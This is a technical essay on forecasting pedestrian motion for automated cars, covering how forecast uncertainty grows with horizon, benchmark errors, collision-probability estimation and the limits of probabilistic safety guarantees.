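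A constant-velocity forecast predicts a pedestrian's position t seconds ahead from the tracker's estimates of the current position and velocity. Along one coordinate, the error in the position estimate has standard deviation s0 and stays the same size at every horizon. The error in the velocity estimate has standard deviation sv and shifts the forecast by t times that error, which adds sv²·t² to the variance.

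The pedestrian also speeds up and slows down. Suppose this happens through small random pushes, each independent of the last, so that after t seconds the velocity has changed by a random amount with variance q·t. The constant q, in m²/s³, measures how restless the walker is. A push at time u has t − u seconds left in which to act, so a velocity change of dv moves the final position by (t − u)·dv. Independent variances add, which gives

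∫₀ᵗ q·(t − u)² du = q·t³/3.

If the errors in position and velocity are also independent, then

variance(t) = s0² + sv²·t² + q·t³/3.

The table uses s0 = 0.1 m, sv = 0.2 m/s and q = 0.1 m²/s³. These values are illustrative, not measured.

| Horizon | Position error (m²) | Velocity error (m²) | Accelerations (m²) | Standard deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 3 s | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
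| 5 s | 0.01 | 1.00 | 4.17 | 2.3 |
| 8 s | 0.01 | 2.56 | 17.07 | 4.4 |

After 3sv²/q, or 1.2 seconds, the random accelerations add more to the forecast variance than the velocity error does. Better tracking therefore helps mainly at the start. Halving sv cuts the standard deviation by 20% at 1 second but by only 5% at 8 seconds. At long horizons, the standard deviation grows as t to the power 1.5, so doubling the horizon nearly triples it. A car braking gently from 50 km/h takes about 5 seconds to stop, and by then the band that contains the pedestrian 95% of the time is 9 m wide.

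The cubic term probably overstates the uncertainty at long horizons, because nothing in the model brings a pedestrian's velocity back to normal after a push. After 8 seconds, the pushes alone give the velocity a standard deviation of 0.9 m/s, which is a lot for someone who normally walks at 1.4 m/s. Real people tend to return to their usual pace. If the model includes this tendency, the standard deviation of the predicted position eventually grows only with the square root of time.

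### What the formula leaves out

The formula also doesn't account for decisions. After 2.5 seconds, the woman in the earlier example has either stopped at the kerb or walked 1.5 m beyond it. The formula centres its Gaussian on the point beyond the kerb, with a standard deviation of 0.88 m, and gives a 13% chance that she is less than half a metre past the kerb. The true chance is 50%. A larger q would raise the 13%, but only by spreading probability over places where she will certainly not be. The uncertainty about her position also doesn't grow smoothly. The two futures coincide until she reaches the kerb, 1.4 seconds from now, so a forecast can be narrow up to that point. After that, they separate at walking speed.

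Walls and destinations have the opposite effect and keep the distribution from spreading. If a man is walking down the middle of a 3 m pavement between a building and the road, the formula, applied sideways with the same parameters, puts 37% of the probability for his position 8 seconds ahead inside the building. Similarly, the distribution for someone heading to a bus stop will stop spreading once they arrive.

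Pedestrians also react to the car. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) adds two inputs to a network that forecasts pedestrian movement at an intersection in Aachen, Germany. One is the time to collision with each of up to nine vehicles, assuming that everyone keeps their present velocity. The other is whether the pedestrian is on the zebra crossing or in one of three places where people cross informally. The network forecasts 2.4 seconds ahead with these inputs frozen at their observed values, so if the car then starts to brake and the pedestrian takes that as an invitation to cross, the forecast cannot account for it. This may be tolerable over 2.4 seconds, but over 8 seconds the car's actions are one of the main causes of what the pedestrian does.

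### Marginal and joint forecasts

The formula gives a separate Gaussian for each moment, known as a per-step or marginal distribution. A joint distribution covers the whole trajectory, and so includes how the position at one moment depends on the position at another. For the random walker, the covariance between the positions at an earlier time s and a later time t is

cov(s, t) = s0² + sv²·s·t + q·(s²·t/2 − s³/6).

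With the values above, the pedestrian's positions at 3 and 5 seconds have a correlation of 0.94. If she is 1 m ahead of the forecast at 3 seconds, she will on average be 1.9 m ahead at 5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.8 m instead of 2.3 m. If the forecast doesn't include the covariance between times, a program that draws her positions at 4.6 and 5.0 seconds independently will typically move her 3 m in 0.4 seconds, which is sprinting speed.

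The marginal distribution is enough to calculate the risk at one moment, but the total risk over several seconds requires the joint distribution, as the earlier 10% example showed. The joint distribution also shows how much the car can expect to learn by waiting. Three seconds from now, the car will have measured the pedestrian's position and speed again. Its forecast for five seconds from now will then be only two seconds ahead and have a standard deviation of 0.7 m.

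Many road predictors model only part of the correlation between time steps. *RetroMotion* (2025) outputs six trajectories per road user, each with a spread at every step and a single weight that holds for all steps, so a path in the crossing mode stays in that mode. The mixture omits the correlation within a mode, such as when someone who is ahead of the predicted path at 3 seconds is still ahead at 5.

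A forecast can also cover several road users jointly. Six trajectories for a pedestrian and six for a car make 36 combinations, and eight road users with six each make about 1.7 million. Many combinations are impossible because they put the pedestrian and the car in the same place at the same time. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) adds that confidence scores learned for individual road users do not rank the combinations reliably. Its predictor instead outputs a few forecasts of the whole scene and gives each one a single score. On pairs of interacting road users, treating *RetroMotion*'s separate forecasts as joint raised the final error of the best forecast from 1.87 to 2.01 m.

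Forecasting interacting vehicles jointly helps more at longer horizons. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) trained the same simple network to forecast pairs of interacting vehicles either separately or jointly. At 3 seconds both versions had an average error of 0.65 m. The joint version's error was 0.07 m lower at 5 seconds and 0.35 m lower at 8 seconds (3.81 m against 4.16 m). They did not run this comparison on pedestrians.

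Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe a Waymo model that is joint in both senses. It moves eight road users forward one short step at a time, choosing each displacement from a fixed list. The probability of a complete scene is a product over steps and road users,

p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = Πₜ Πₘ p(aₜᵐ | all earlier moves of all eight, S),

where S is the observed scene, aₜᵐ is the move of road user m at step t, and Aₜ is the set of all eight moves at that step. Within one step the road users move independently, but each can respond to the others at the next. Sampling from the model produces whole scenes lasting 11 seconds.

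### Measured error at 3, 5 and 8 seconds

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Ettinger and colleagues introduced, contains road users' tracks recorded from Waymo's cars in six US cities. Its test asks for forecasts up to 8 seconds ahead from 1 second of history. Most papers report one average over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists and over all horizons, which hides the growth. *RedMotion* (2023) gives the pedestrian results separately, for the best of six trajectories:

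| Horizon | Average error, minADE (m) | Final error, minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.17 | 0.31 | 6.4% |
| 5 s | 0.32 | 0.65 | 9.0% |
| 8 s | 0.57 | 1.26 | 12.4% |

A miss means that none of the six trajectories came within a set distance of where the person went. The miss rate doubles even though this distance increases with the horizon.

The final error grows 4.1-fold between 3 and 8 seconds, and the standard deviation in the illustrative formula grows 3.9-fold. These are different quantities, so the agreement is partly luck, but it suggests the error grows faster than in proportion to time over this range. Vehicle positions are harder to forecast because vehicles move faster, and their final error at 8 seconds is 2.43 m. But an error of 1.26 m for a pedestrian can be the difference between the kerb and the car's lane.

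These errors are small partly because each forecast has six attempts. With a simpler version of *RedMotion* and all types of road user, going from 6 to 16 trajectories cut the final error at 8 seconds from 1.95 to 1.39 m, although the network had no new information about the road users. Better models have reduced the error less. The 2026 results in *Mode-as-Sequence* include a final error of 1.08 m for a single model, averaged over horizons and types of road user, against 1.17 m for *RedMotion* in 2023.

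In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, the single-path constant-velocity forecast had an average error of 1.55 m for pedestrians over 8 seconds, which can be used to check the illustrative parameters. If the errors in both coordinates are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the mean distance error is 1.25σ, and averaging this over the 8 seconds gives 2.3 m. Lowering q to about 0.03 m²/s³ makes the formula match the measured error and reduces the standard deviation at 8 seconds from 4.4 to 2.8 m. The standard deviation for pedestrians in general may be lower still, because the test over-represents people who turn or change speed.

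An average of this kind also mixes many people who walk straight on with a few who turn, and a Gaussian fits this mixture badly. *RetroMotion* let its network model the spread around each trajectory with either a Gaussian or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. The Gaussian share stayed below 15% throughout training.

It is unclear whether more data would flatten the growth. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of different sizes on up to 447,000 hours of driving. The loss kept falling with more computation, but the curve fitted much better with a constant added, which suggests a floor that no larger model would get below. The floor could come from aleatoric uncertainty, repeated passes over the same data, or detail lost between the sensors and the predictor, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

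### The view from the car, from 2017 on

Before these datasets existed, on-board forecasts rarely reached a full second. In *Long-Term On-Board Prediction of People in Traffic Scenes under Uncertainty*, Bhattacharyya, Fritz and Schiele (2017) aimed for one second because a car at 25 mph covers roughly its braking distance in that time. They forecast 15 video frames, or 0.9 seconds, using inner-city driving videos from the Cityscapes dataset, recorded by a camera on a moving car.

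When a car turns, a pedestrian who is standing still moves across its camera image. The design therefore uses two networks. The first predicts the car's speed and steering angle from their recent values and the current image. The second uses that prediction and the pedestrian's past bounding boxes, the rectangles a detector draws around a person, to forecast the next 15 boxes. It outputs a mean and a variance for each box, and it runs 50 times with dropout switched on. These runs take the place of the networks in a deep ensemble, so the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated in the same way.

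The table shows results for the second network on its own, without a prediction of the car's motion. In the last row, the network received the car's true future motion.

| Forecast | Mean squared error (pixels²) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 1,098 | not given |
| Recurrent network, single path | 650 | 7.77 |
| With aleatoric uncertainty | 750 | 5.54 |
| With both kinds | 618 | 4.13 |
| With both kinds and the car's true future motion | 343 | 3.88 |

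Adding only the aleatoric variance improved the NLL but made the predicted path less accurate, because the network could widen its variance instead of correcting a poor mean. Adding the epistemic part fixed this, although Bhattacharyya and colleagues partly credit dropout, which also prevents overfitting. The complete system, with predicted car motion, reached 505. Its estimated uncertainty rose and fell with its actual error. They describe this uncertainty as an upper bound on the error, but the pattern was observed in one test set and is not guaranteed.

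The largest gain in the table comes from knowing where the car will go, and an automated car already has most of this information because it has planned its route. Most road predictors now also work in ground coordinates, where a standing pedestrian's position stays fixed as the car moves. That has helped the horizon grow from 0.9 seconds to 8 and then 11. Forecasts in image coordinates remain short. *SGNetPose+* (2025) forecasts only 1.5 seconds ahead on JAAD, a set of dashboard-camera videos of pedestrians, and its mean squared error there rises from 63 pixels² at 0.5 seconds to 347 pixels² at 1.5 seconds.

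Forecast horizons have lengthened faster than methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty have improved. *RedMotion*, *RetroMotion* and Waymo's 11-second model learn a distribution from data, but none separately estimates the uncertainty that comes from having little training data on an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian. *RedMotion* lists its lack of tests on unfamiliar cases as a limitation.

### Tens of seconds ahead

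Error can grow sharply when a short-range predictor is run repeatedly on its own output to lengthen a forecast. *From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting* (Mangalam, An and colleagues, 2020) tested this with PECNet, a network that predicts an endpoint first. PECNet was trained to forecast 5 seconds and run repeatedly to reach 30. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, the average error of the best of 20 trajectories was 261 pixels, against 72 for the same network trained on 30 seconds directly. On inD, drone footage of German intersections, it was 342 against 20. After the first round, the network's input contains its own prediction errors, which were not in its training data. *Goal-driven Long-Term Trajectory Prediction* (Tran, Le and Tran, 2020) also identifies accumulating errors as a problem and proposes estimating the destination instead.

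Mangalam and colleagues' own predictor, Y-net, works backwards from the destination:

1. One network labels each part of an overhead image as pavement, road, terrain, tree or structure.
2. A second network combines the labels with 5 seconds of the person's track, and outputs a heat map of where the person will be in 30 seconds and another for 15 seconds.
3. The program draws 10,000 points from the 30-second map and groups them into 20 goals.
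4. For each goal it multiplies the 15-second map by a Gaussian centred halfway along the straight line to the goal, and picks a waypoint from the result. This removes waypoints on roads that lead elsewhere.
5. A third network fills in the path through the waypoint to the goal.

Y-net's average error in 30-second forecasts was 48 pixels on the Stanford data and 15 on inD. Its final error on the Stanford data was 67 pixels, compared with 12 in the usual 4.8-second test. The error was less than six times larger over a horizon about six times longer, whereas growth as t to the power 1.5 would have made it nearly sixteen times larger. The comparison is rough because the two tests use differently prepared tracks, but slower growth is expected once destinations and walls limit where people can go. Some of the accuracy comes from choosing the 20 goals well. With randomly drawn goals, the final error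 was 87 pixels.

Mangalam and colleagues call uncertainty about the goal epistemic, because the pedestrian knows the goal and the predictor does not. But more tracks of other people would not reveal where this person is going, so the uncertainty behaves as aleatoric unless the predictor gets a new input that reveals the goal. Mangalam and colleagues use "aleatoric" only for the choice of path to a known goal, which also matters at 30 seconds. Allowing five paths per goal instead of one cut the average error from 48 to 39 pixels, though it also gave the predictor 100 attempts instead of 20.

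*EgoNeMo* (2026) forecasts up to 32 seconds ahead without an overhead image, using a robot's lidar scan to predict how people typically move through each part of the scene. In places the model had not seen before, its errors at 32 seconds were slightly lower than those of another predictor, ViTE, which did better on most other measures. The scan covers only the robot's surroundings, so the model has no information about the scene beyond them.

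These methods matter for driving, even though no car needs 30 seconds to avoid a pedestrian, because a destination also narrows the forecast for the seconds before the person gets there.

### What helps at which horizon

Body pose helps with short-term forecasts because a leg swinging forward or a torso starting to turn shows the next step or two. Adding the positions of a pedestrian's joints to the bounding box input in *SGNetPose+* reduced every error measure on JAAD by 8% to 16%, at horizons up to 1.5 seconds. Gaze probably helps over a similar range, since a look towards the car suggests that the person has noticed it and may wait, but the *SGNetPose+* comparison does not isolate the effect of gaze.

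A map matters more as the forecast gets longer, though less for pedestrians than for cars. In 8-second tests by Ettinger and colleagues, adding lanes, road edges and crosswalks to a network that otherwise used only the road user's own past motion cut the average error for vehicles by 41%, from 2.63 to 1.54 m. For pedestrians, it fell only from 0.73 to 0.66 m. But the share of pedestrians whom all six predicted trajectories missed dropped from 22% to 14%, so the map seems to help most with people who don't walk straight ahead. Adding traffic lights to the map changed almost nothing for pedestrians, which is surprising because signals should help predict who is about to cross.

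Goals already help at 4.8 seconds, as SpecFlow's endpoint stage showed, and at 30 seconds they seem nearly indispensable. On the Stanford data, Mangalam and colleagues measured a final error at 30 seconds of 308 pixels for Social-GAN, which has no explicit goal, 118 for PECNet, which has one, and 67 for Y-net, which also uses the image of the scene. The three networks differ in other ways too, so not all of the gap is due to goals.

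## From a predicted distribution to a collision probability

To decide whether to brake, a planner needs one number from the predicted distribution: the probability that the car will hit the pedestrian if it keeps to its plan. A collision happens when the footprints of the two, the areas of ground they cover, overlap. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, write the probability for two vehicles as the integral of the predicted density over every position and heading at which the footprints intersect. A pedestrian is simpler, because a disc can stand in for the body and a disc has no heading. Enlarge the car's outline by the disc's radius on all sides and call the result A. The two collide when the disc's centre is inside A, so

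P(overlap at time t) = ∫∫ p_t(x, y) dx dy, taken over A(t).

If the car's future position is also uncertain, and both errors are Gaussian and independent, the same integral applies to the difference between the two positions, with their covariance matrices added. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi, 2023) derives this step.

For a mixture of modes, the integral is the weighted sum of the integrals for each mode. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) simulates pedestrians who have a 2.5% chance of starting to cross at each step. The mode in which someone crosses after two steps has a weight of 0.975 × 0.025, or 2.4%, so it adds at most 2.4 percentage points to the total risk, even if a collision in that mode is certain. Some planners leave out the weights and limit the risk within each mode separately.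 With a 5% limit, such a planner would still brake to avoid that collision.

Now take a car whose swept path, enlarged by the pedestrian's radius, reaches 1.3 m to either side of its centreline. At the moment the car passes, the forecast puts the pedestrian's mean position 2.0 m from that line. A deterministic forecast gives a gap of 0.7 m and no collision. If the position across the road is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the near edge of the strip is 0.7 m from the mean and the far edge 3.3 m, so

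P = Φ(−0.7/σ) − Φ(−3.3/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. The probability is 8% at σ = 0.5 m, 27% at 1.13 m, 19% at 5 m and 10% at 10 m. The same 0.7 m gap can therefore mean very different risks, and the risk does not simply rise with the uncertainty.

### Shortcuts for the integral

The formula above is simple because the strip is long and only the sideways position matters. At a single instant, the enlarged outline is a rectangle with rounded corners, and a two-dimensional Gaussian has no closed-form integral over that shape. Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017), in *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, describe a common simplification that ignores the correlation between the two coordinates, so the integral splits into two one-dimensional ones. To avoid the same difficulty, *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and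 Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the round footprint of a robot and a person with a square.

A cruder method multiplies the density at the centre of the footprint by the footprint's area. A cautious variant uses the highest density anywhere in the footprint, so its answer is never too low. A third shortcut, projection, counts any position beyond the footprint's near edge as a collision. The table applies all three to the example, using the strip's 2.6 m width instead of an area.

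| σ (m) | Exact | Density at the centre × width | Highest density × width | Near edge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.07% | 78% | 8% |
| 1.13 | 27% | 19% | 76% | 27% |
| 5 | 19% | 19% | 21% | 44% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 47% |

Multiplying density by area is accurate only when the distribution is nearly flat across the footprint. At σ = 0.5 m it understates the risk by a factor of more than 100, and emergency braking depends on such confident, short-range forecasts. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) strictly limits the approximation to robots of negligible radius. The cautious variant, which uses the highest density, overstates the risk. In a three-dimensional test with a robot close to an obstacle, *Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty* (2021) reports a collision probability of 5.7% by numerical integration,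 10% using the density at the centre and 72% using the highest density.

Planners for crowds still use the shortcut because it turns into a simple constraint. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, require density times area to stay below a limit p. Solving for the distance d between robot and predicted mean, measured in standard deviations, gives

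d² ≥ −2 ln( p √det(2πΣ) / A ),

where A is the area of a disc whose radius is the robot's plus the pedestrian's. As the forecast widens, the determinant grows, and at some point the right-hand side becomes negative and the constraint disappears. With a combined radius of 1.3 m and a limit of 5%, that happens once σ exceeds 4.1 m. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also set a fixed minimum distance from the predicted mean and add a cost that rises as d shrinks. The uncertainty therefore still influences the robot's path, but nothing enforces the 5% limit any longer.

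Projection avoids this. Nayak and Eskandarian draw a line from the robot to the pedestrian and consider only the uncertainty along it, σₐ. The condition that the chance of a collision stays below δ becomes a required clearance between the predicted mean and the near edge:

clearance ≥ σₐ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ).

The region beyond the edge contains the whole footprint, so any error in the result overstates the risk. In the table, the result is accurate for narrow forecasts but much too high for wide ones, where it approaches 50%.

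The most general method is to draw positions from the forecast, test each for overlap and report the colliding share. It accepts any shape of footprint or distribution, including trajectories from a diffusion model, for which no formula exists. The cost is noise. If the true probability is 8%, an estimate from 64 draws has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, and one from 256 draws has 1.7. Tolksdorf and colleagues point to a practical consequence for planners that search for the best path step by step. Near the risk limit, an unlucky draw can make a path that was acceptable a moment ago unacceptable, so the search may not settle and the same scene may produce different plans. Their alternative covers each vehicle with N equal circles, of radius

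r = √( (l/2N)² + w²/4 )

for a vehicle of length l and width w, and integrates over those. The answer is the same every time and is never too low. Three circles over a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide have a radius of 1.17 m, against a true half-width of 0.9 m, so the price is a car that is effectively up to 27 cm wider on each side.

### Why a very vague forecast looks safe

In the example, the collision probability peaks at 32%, when σ is 1.8 m, and then falls. At σ = 0.5 m, the strip starts 1.4 standard deviations from the mean and is 5.2 standard deviations wide. At σ = 10 m, it starts 0.07 standard deviations from the mean and is 0.26 wide. Measured this way, widening the forecast moves the strip closer to the most likely position but also narrows it. At first the move toward the mean has the larger effect, so the probability rises. Near the mean the density is almost flat, so moving closer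 adds almost nothing, and the narrowing makes the probability fall.

Satellite operators call this probability dilution. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) attributes it to the set of colliding positions being bounded. The near-edge projection does not show it because its collision region has no far side. According to the paper, if the uncertainty in the distance between two satellites is ten times their combined radius, the operator will compute at least a 99.5% chance of a miss whatever the tracking data show, even if the satellites are about to collide. NASA's conjunction team at Goddard treats a computed probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold catches 91% of impending head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius, 65% when it is twenty times, and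 none when it is more than 34 times.

Lengthening the forecast horizon is enough to bring pedestrian forecasts into the same region. Suppose the mean predicted position stays 2.0 m from the centreline and the standard deviation grows as in the previous section's illustrative walking model.

| Horizon | σ (m) | Probability of being in the strip | Highest possible probability for a 1.3 m disc |
|---|---|---|---|
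| 1 s | 0.29 | 0.8% | 100% |
| 3 s | 1.13 | 27% | 49% |
| 5 s | 2.3 | 31% | 15% |
| 8 s | 4.4 | 21% | 4% |

The last column is for planners that test for overlap in both dimensions at one instant, using a disc instead of a long strip. It equals 1 − exp(−r²/2σ²), which assumes the worst case, where the predicted mean is at the disc's centre. A planner with a 5% limit per time step could not reject any path because of a pedestrian's predicted position 8 seconds ahead, even a path straight through that position. With a standard deviation of 2.8 m, which fits recorded pedestrians better, the maximum probability is about 10%, and the same planner would react only when the predicted mean was very close to the car's path.

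When a wider forecast lowers the collision probability, the lower number may or may not be wrong, depending on where the uncertainty comes from. Balch and colleagues imagine two satellites on a collision course, one of which fires a badly controlled thruster in a random direction. A stronger thrust makes a miss more likely, so variance in the motion itself lowers the risk. Worse tracking data increases only the variance in the estimate, which leaves the risk unchanged because it does not move either satellite. A woman who may wander anywhere in a square over the next 8 seconds resembles the satellite with the random thruster, and a 4% chance that she is in front of the car at a given instant may be correct. If the forecast is wide because the detector keeps losing her behind parked cars, or because the training data contained nobody like her, a low probability reflects a lack of information.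 The ensemble formula adds the two kinds of variance together, so a planner that receives only the total cannot distinguish these cases.

Balch and colleagues conclude that probability is the wrong way to express uncertainty about a fixed quantity, and they would rather have operators act whenever the uncertainty ellipsoids around two satellites overlap. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that there is a problem but attribute it to the usual Bayesian calculation, which starts from a flat prior over positions and then derives a distance from them. They simulated satellites that would barely collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2.00, and drew 100,000 noisy observations at each noise level. The Bayesian confidence in a miss rose as the noise grew. Their alternative is a confidence distribution, built so that its intervals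 contain the true value as often as stated. It gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only 5% of cases. In one of their examples, with an observed distance of 5.00 and noise of 2.50, the Bayesian probability of collision is just under 5%, while the confidence distribution gives 22%.

Neither remedy transfers easily to a car. An overlap rule based on 95% regions would keep the car out of a band 9 m wide at 5 seconds, so it could not drive on most streets. A pedestrian's future position is also not a fixed quantity that better measurement would reveal, so part of the dilution is legitimate. But a car can look again within a second, which a satellite operator often can't do. A low probability from a wide forecast is therefore a reason to postpone the decision, provided the car can still stop when the forecast narrows.

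### Adding risk over time steps and pedestrians

A driver would want to know whether the car will hit anyone in the next few seconds, but the overlap probability is for a single instant. Integrating it over time gives a number of seconds rather than a probability, as Altendorfer and Wilkmann observe. Another common method is to take the highest value over the period, but this misses every path that collides only at other times.

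The usual answer is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

P(any collision) ≤ Σᵢ Σₜ P(overlap with pedestrian i at step t).

The union bound adds up the collision probabilities for each pedestrian at each time step. It doesn't require knowing how these events depend on each other, so it is convenient when a predictor outputs a separate Gaussian for each step. To keep the total below a limit δ with m pedestrians and H steps, a planner can require each probability to stay below δ/(mH). *CC-VPSTO* (2024) describes this rule and then improves on it by bounding the joint probability directly. A planner can also divide δ unevenly and assign most of it to the steps where passing close is hardest to avoid.

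The union bound is nearly exact for separate people with small, independent risks. Ten pedestrians at 1% each give a sum of 10%, and the true figure is 9.6%. The bound can be far off for successive time steps. In the earlier example, a pedestrian had a 10% chance of being in the car's way for all twelve steps. Treating the steps as independent gave 72%, and the union bound gives 120% because it counts the same event twelve times. Frey, Steiner and How (2020) show in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* that finer time steps make this worse, since each path that stays in collision is counted at more steps. Paiola and colleagues point out that if the steps are treated as independent, the computed risk of any path tends to 100% as the number of steps grows.

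Coarse time steps can cause the opposite error, making the sum too low. At 50 km/h a car covers 5.6 m in the usual 0.4-second step. If its enlarged outline is 5.1 m long, there is a half-metre gap between one tested position and the next, and the sum would not count a pedestrian standing there.

A better method counts only entries into collision. Altendorfer and Wilkmann consider the boundary around the car and calculate the rate at which probability flows inwards across it. For the front edge, at x = x₀, the rate is

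dP/dt = −∫∫ ẋ · p_t(x₀, y, ẋ) dy dẋ, over ẋ ≤ 0 and the car's width,

where ẋ is the speed of the other road user towards the car (negative when approaching). Integrating the rate over the next three seconds gives an upper bound on the chance of a collision in that time. It is a bound because a path that leaves and re-enters counts twice, but in many of their simulations, with three million trajectories each, it was close to the true value. Someone who stays in front of the car is now counted once, whatever the time step. Frey and colleagues use the same idea over short intervals, and their estimate improves as the steps get finer. The method needs the joint distribution of position and velocity at each moment, which most pedestrian predictors do not output.

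Sampling whole trajectories avoids this problem because the samples already include the correlation between steps. The planner counts each trajectory that hits the car at any time once, then divides the total by the number of trajectories sampled.

### What the tail costs

All of this assumes that the distribution is right, and for very small risk limits its far tail decides the answer. The clearance formula for a Gaussian has a counterpart for the fatter-tailed Laplace distribution:

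clearance = (σ/√2) · ln(1/(2δ)).

The table gives the extra distance needed between the pedestrian's predicted mean and the edge of the car's strip, for σ = 0.5 m.

| Risk limit δ | Gaussian (m) | Laplace (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 in a million | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 100 million | 2.8 | 6.3 |

The two distributions have the same mean and standard deviation, and at a collision probability limit of 1 in 10 they require almost the same clearance. At one in a million, the required clearances differ by more than 2 m. If a planner assumes a Gaussian and keeps 2.4 m, but the true distribution is Laplace, the real risk is about 600 in a million. This mistake is realistic because *RetroMotion*'s network mostly predicted the Laplace shape when the shape was not fixed in advance.

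The larger clearance, 4.6 m, is hardly usable. In the illustrative model, σ reaches 0.5 m after 1.6 seconds, and someone running at 3 m/s covers 4.8 m in that time. Keeping 4.6 m away would therefore mean avoiding almost everywhere the pedestrian could reach, which forecasting was meant to make unnecessary.

The union bound further increases the required clearance. With ten pedestrians and twelve time steps, splitting a total collision probability limit of one in a million equally leaves one in 120 million for each pedestrian at each step. This adds 0.4 m to the clearance under a Gaussian distribution and 1.7 m under a Laplace distribution.

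### Do the guarantees hold for real people?

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, tested this on recorded human behaviour. Published planning methods guaranteed safety with a failure rate δ no smaller than 0.001 per planning period. If the period is 10 seconds, a δ of 0.001 means one violation about every three hours of driving. They estimate from US crash data that human drivers have a failure rate below one in 10 million, and argue that automated cars need a δ of one in 100 million or less.

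They used the highD dataset of drone recordings of cars on German motorways, so the results concern drivers, not pedestrians. They cut the recordings into 10-second trajectories, used the first 2 seconds as the observed past, and fitted each type of distribution to the rest. Several choices made the test easy. They kept only training examples whose first 2 seconds matched a test case to within 2 feet, so no model was tested on an unfamiliar situation. They gave the models the lane each car was heading for. And they counted an error only if the car left the predicted region within 2 seconds, assuming the planner would have a new forecast by then.

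Even so, the Gaussian was accurate only down to about δ = 0.01. Below that, the number of cars outside the predicted region could differ from the expected number by orders of magnitude. Mixtures of two, three or four Gaussians did no better at low δ, so missing modes alone did not explain the error. Because a few drivers swerve, the region for one in 10 million was also so wide that it spread into the neighbouring lanes, leaving other cars little room to drive alongside.

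Methods that assume no particular shape for the distribution instead run short of data when δ is small. Quantile regression, which learns a region that contains a given share of trajectories, did better than the Gaussian for δ above 0.1 but deteriorated quickly below that, because hardly any data lie outside the region. The smallest δ at which it stayed accurate was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If that trend held down to a δ of one in 100 million, the method would need trillions of kilometres of recorded driving; for comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. Scenario optimisation, which builds the region from observed trajectories, reached a δ of only about one in 10,000 with 40,000 examples.

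Sampling from a generative model can also take too long. Cheng and colleagues allow 0.05 seconds per trajectory, so the 100 million draws needed for the strictest limit would take over a month. Drawing in batches is much faster, but at the speed of the 256-draw forecast in the corridor experiment described earlier, the same number would still take about ten hours, which is too slow for a car.

The extrapolation to trillions of kilometres goes several powers of ten beyond the measured range, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The inverse relation behind it is solid, because estimating how often an event happens without making assumptions requires seeing it happen. A more serious objection is that the test counts departures from the predicted region, not collisions. A car that leaves its region may have left on the far side, or braked, without hitting anything. The error rate for regions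 is therefore higher than the error rate for collisions, and the three-hour figure does not mean a crash every three hours. Cheng and colleagues also consider the defence that no single part of a system needs to be so reliable if independent parts back each other up. They answer that this works for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour, whose errors are not independent. That seems right for two predictors trained on similar data. It is less convincing for an emergency brake that reacts to where the pedestrian is now, which does not depend on the tail of any forecast.

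They propose to stop treating rare behaviour as random and instead state limits on what people will do, such as that a driver who has yielded will not then speed up to hit the merging car. Later work has moved partly in that direction. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022) learns from motorway data how drivers avoid collisions, and combines this with reachability analysis, which works out every state from which a collision could still follow. The resulting safety rule was less conservative than other common ones. *On Learning the Tail Quantiles of Driving Behavior Distributions* (2023) keeps learned distributions but focuses on their tails, noting that earlier flexible models had not been checked there. It also warns that worst-case analysis can leave a car with no safe action. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025)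 still lists the large number of samples needed for rare, dangerous events as the obstacle to using sample-based regions on the road.

The same test has not yet been done for pedestrians, and the rule-based remedy looks weaker for them. Motorway drivers follow lanes and signals and have a strong interest in not crashing, but children, drunk people and people looking at their phones can break a limit such as "someone waiting at the kerb will not step out". The only limit that always holds is how fast a person can run, and over the 1.6 seconds of the example it is no tighter than the Laplace tail.

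## Choosing a manoeuvre under collision risk

The simplest rule compares two costs. If p is the probability that the car will hit the pedestrian unless it brakes, C is the cost of that collision and B is the cost of braking, the car should brake when

p · C > B, or equivalently p > B/C.

If a planner is set to treat a collision as 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary slowdown, it should brake once the probability of collision exceeds 0.1%.

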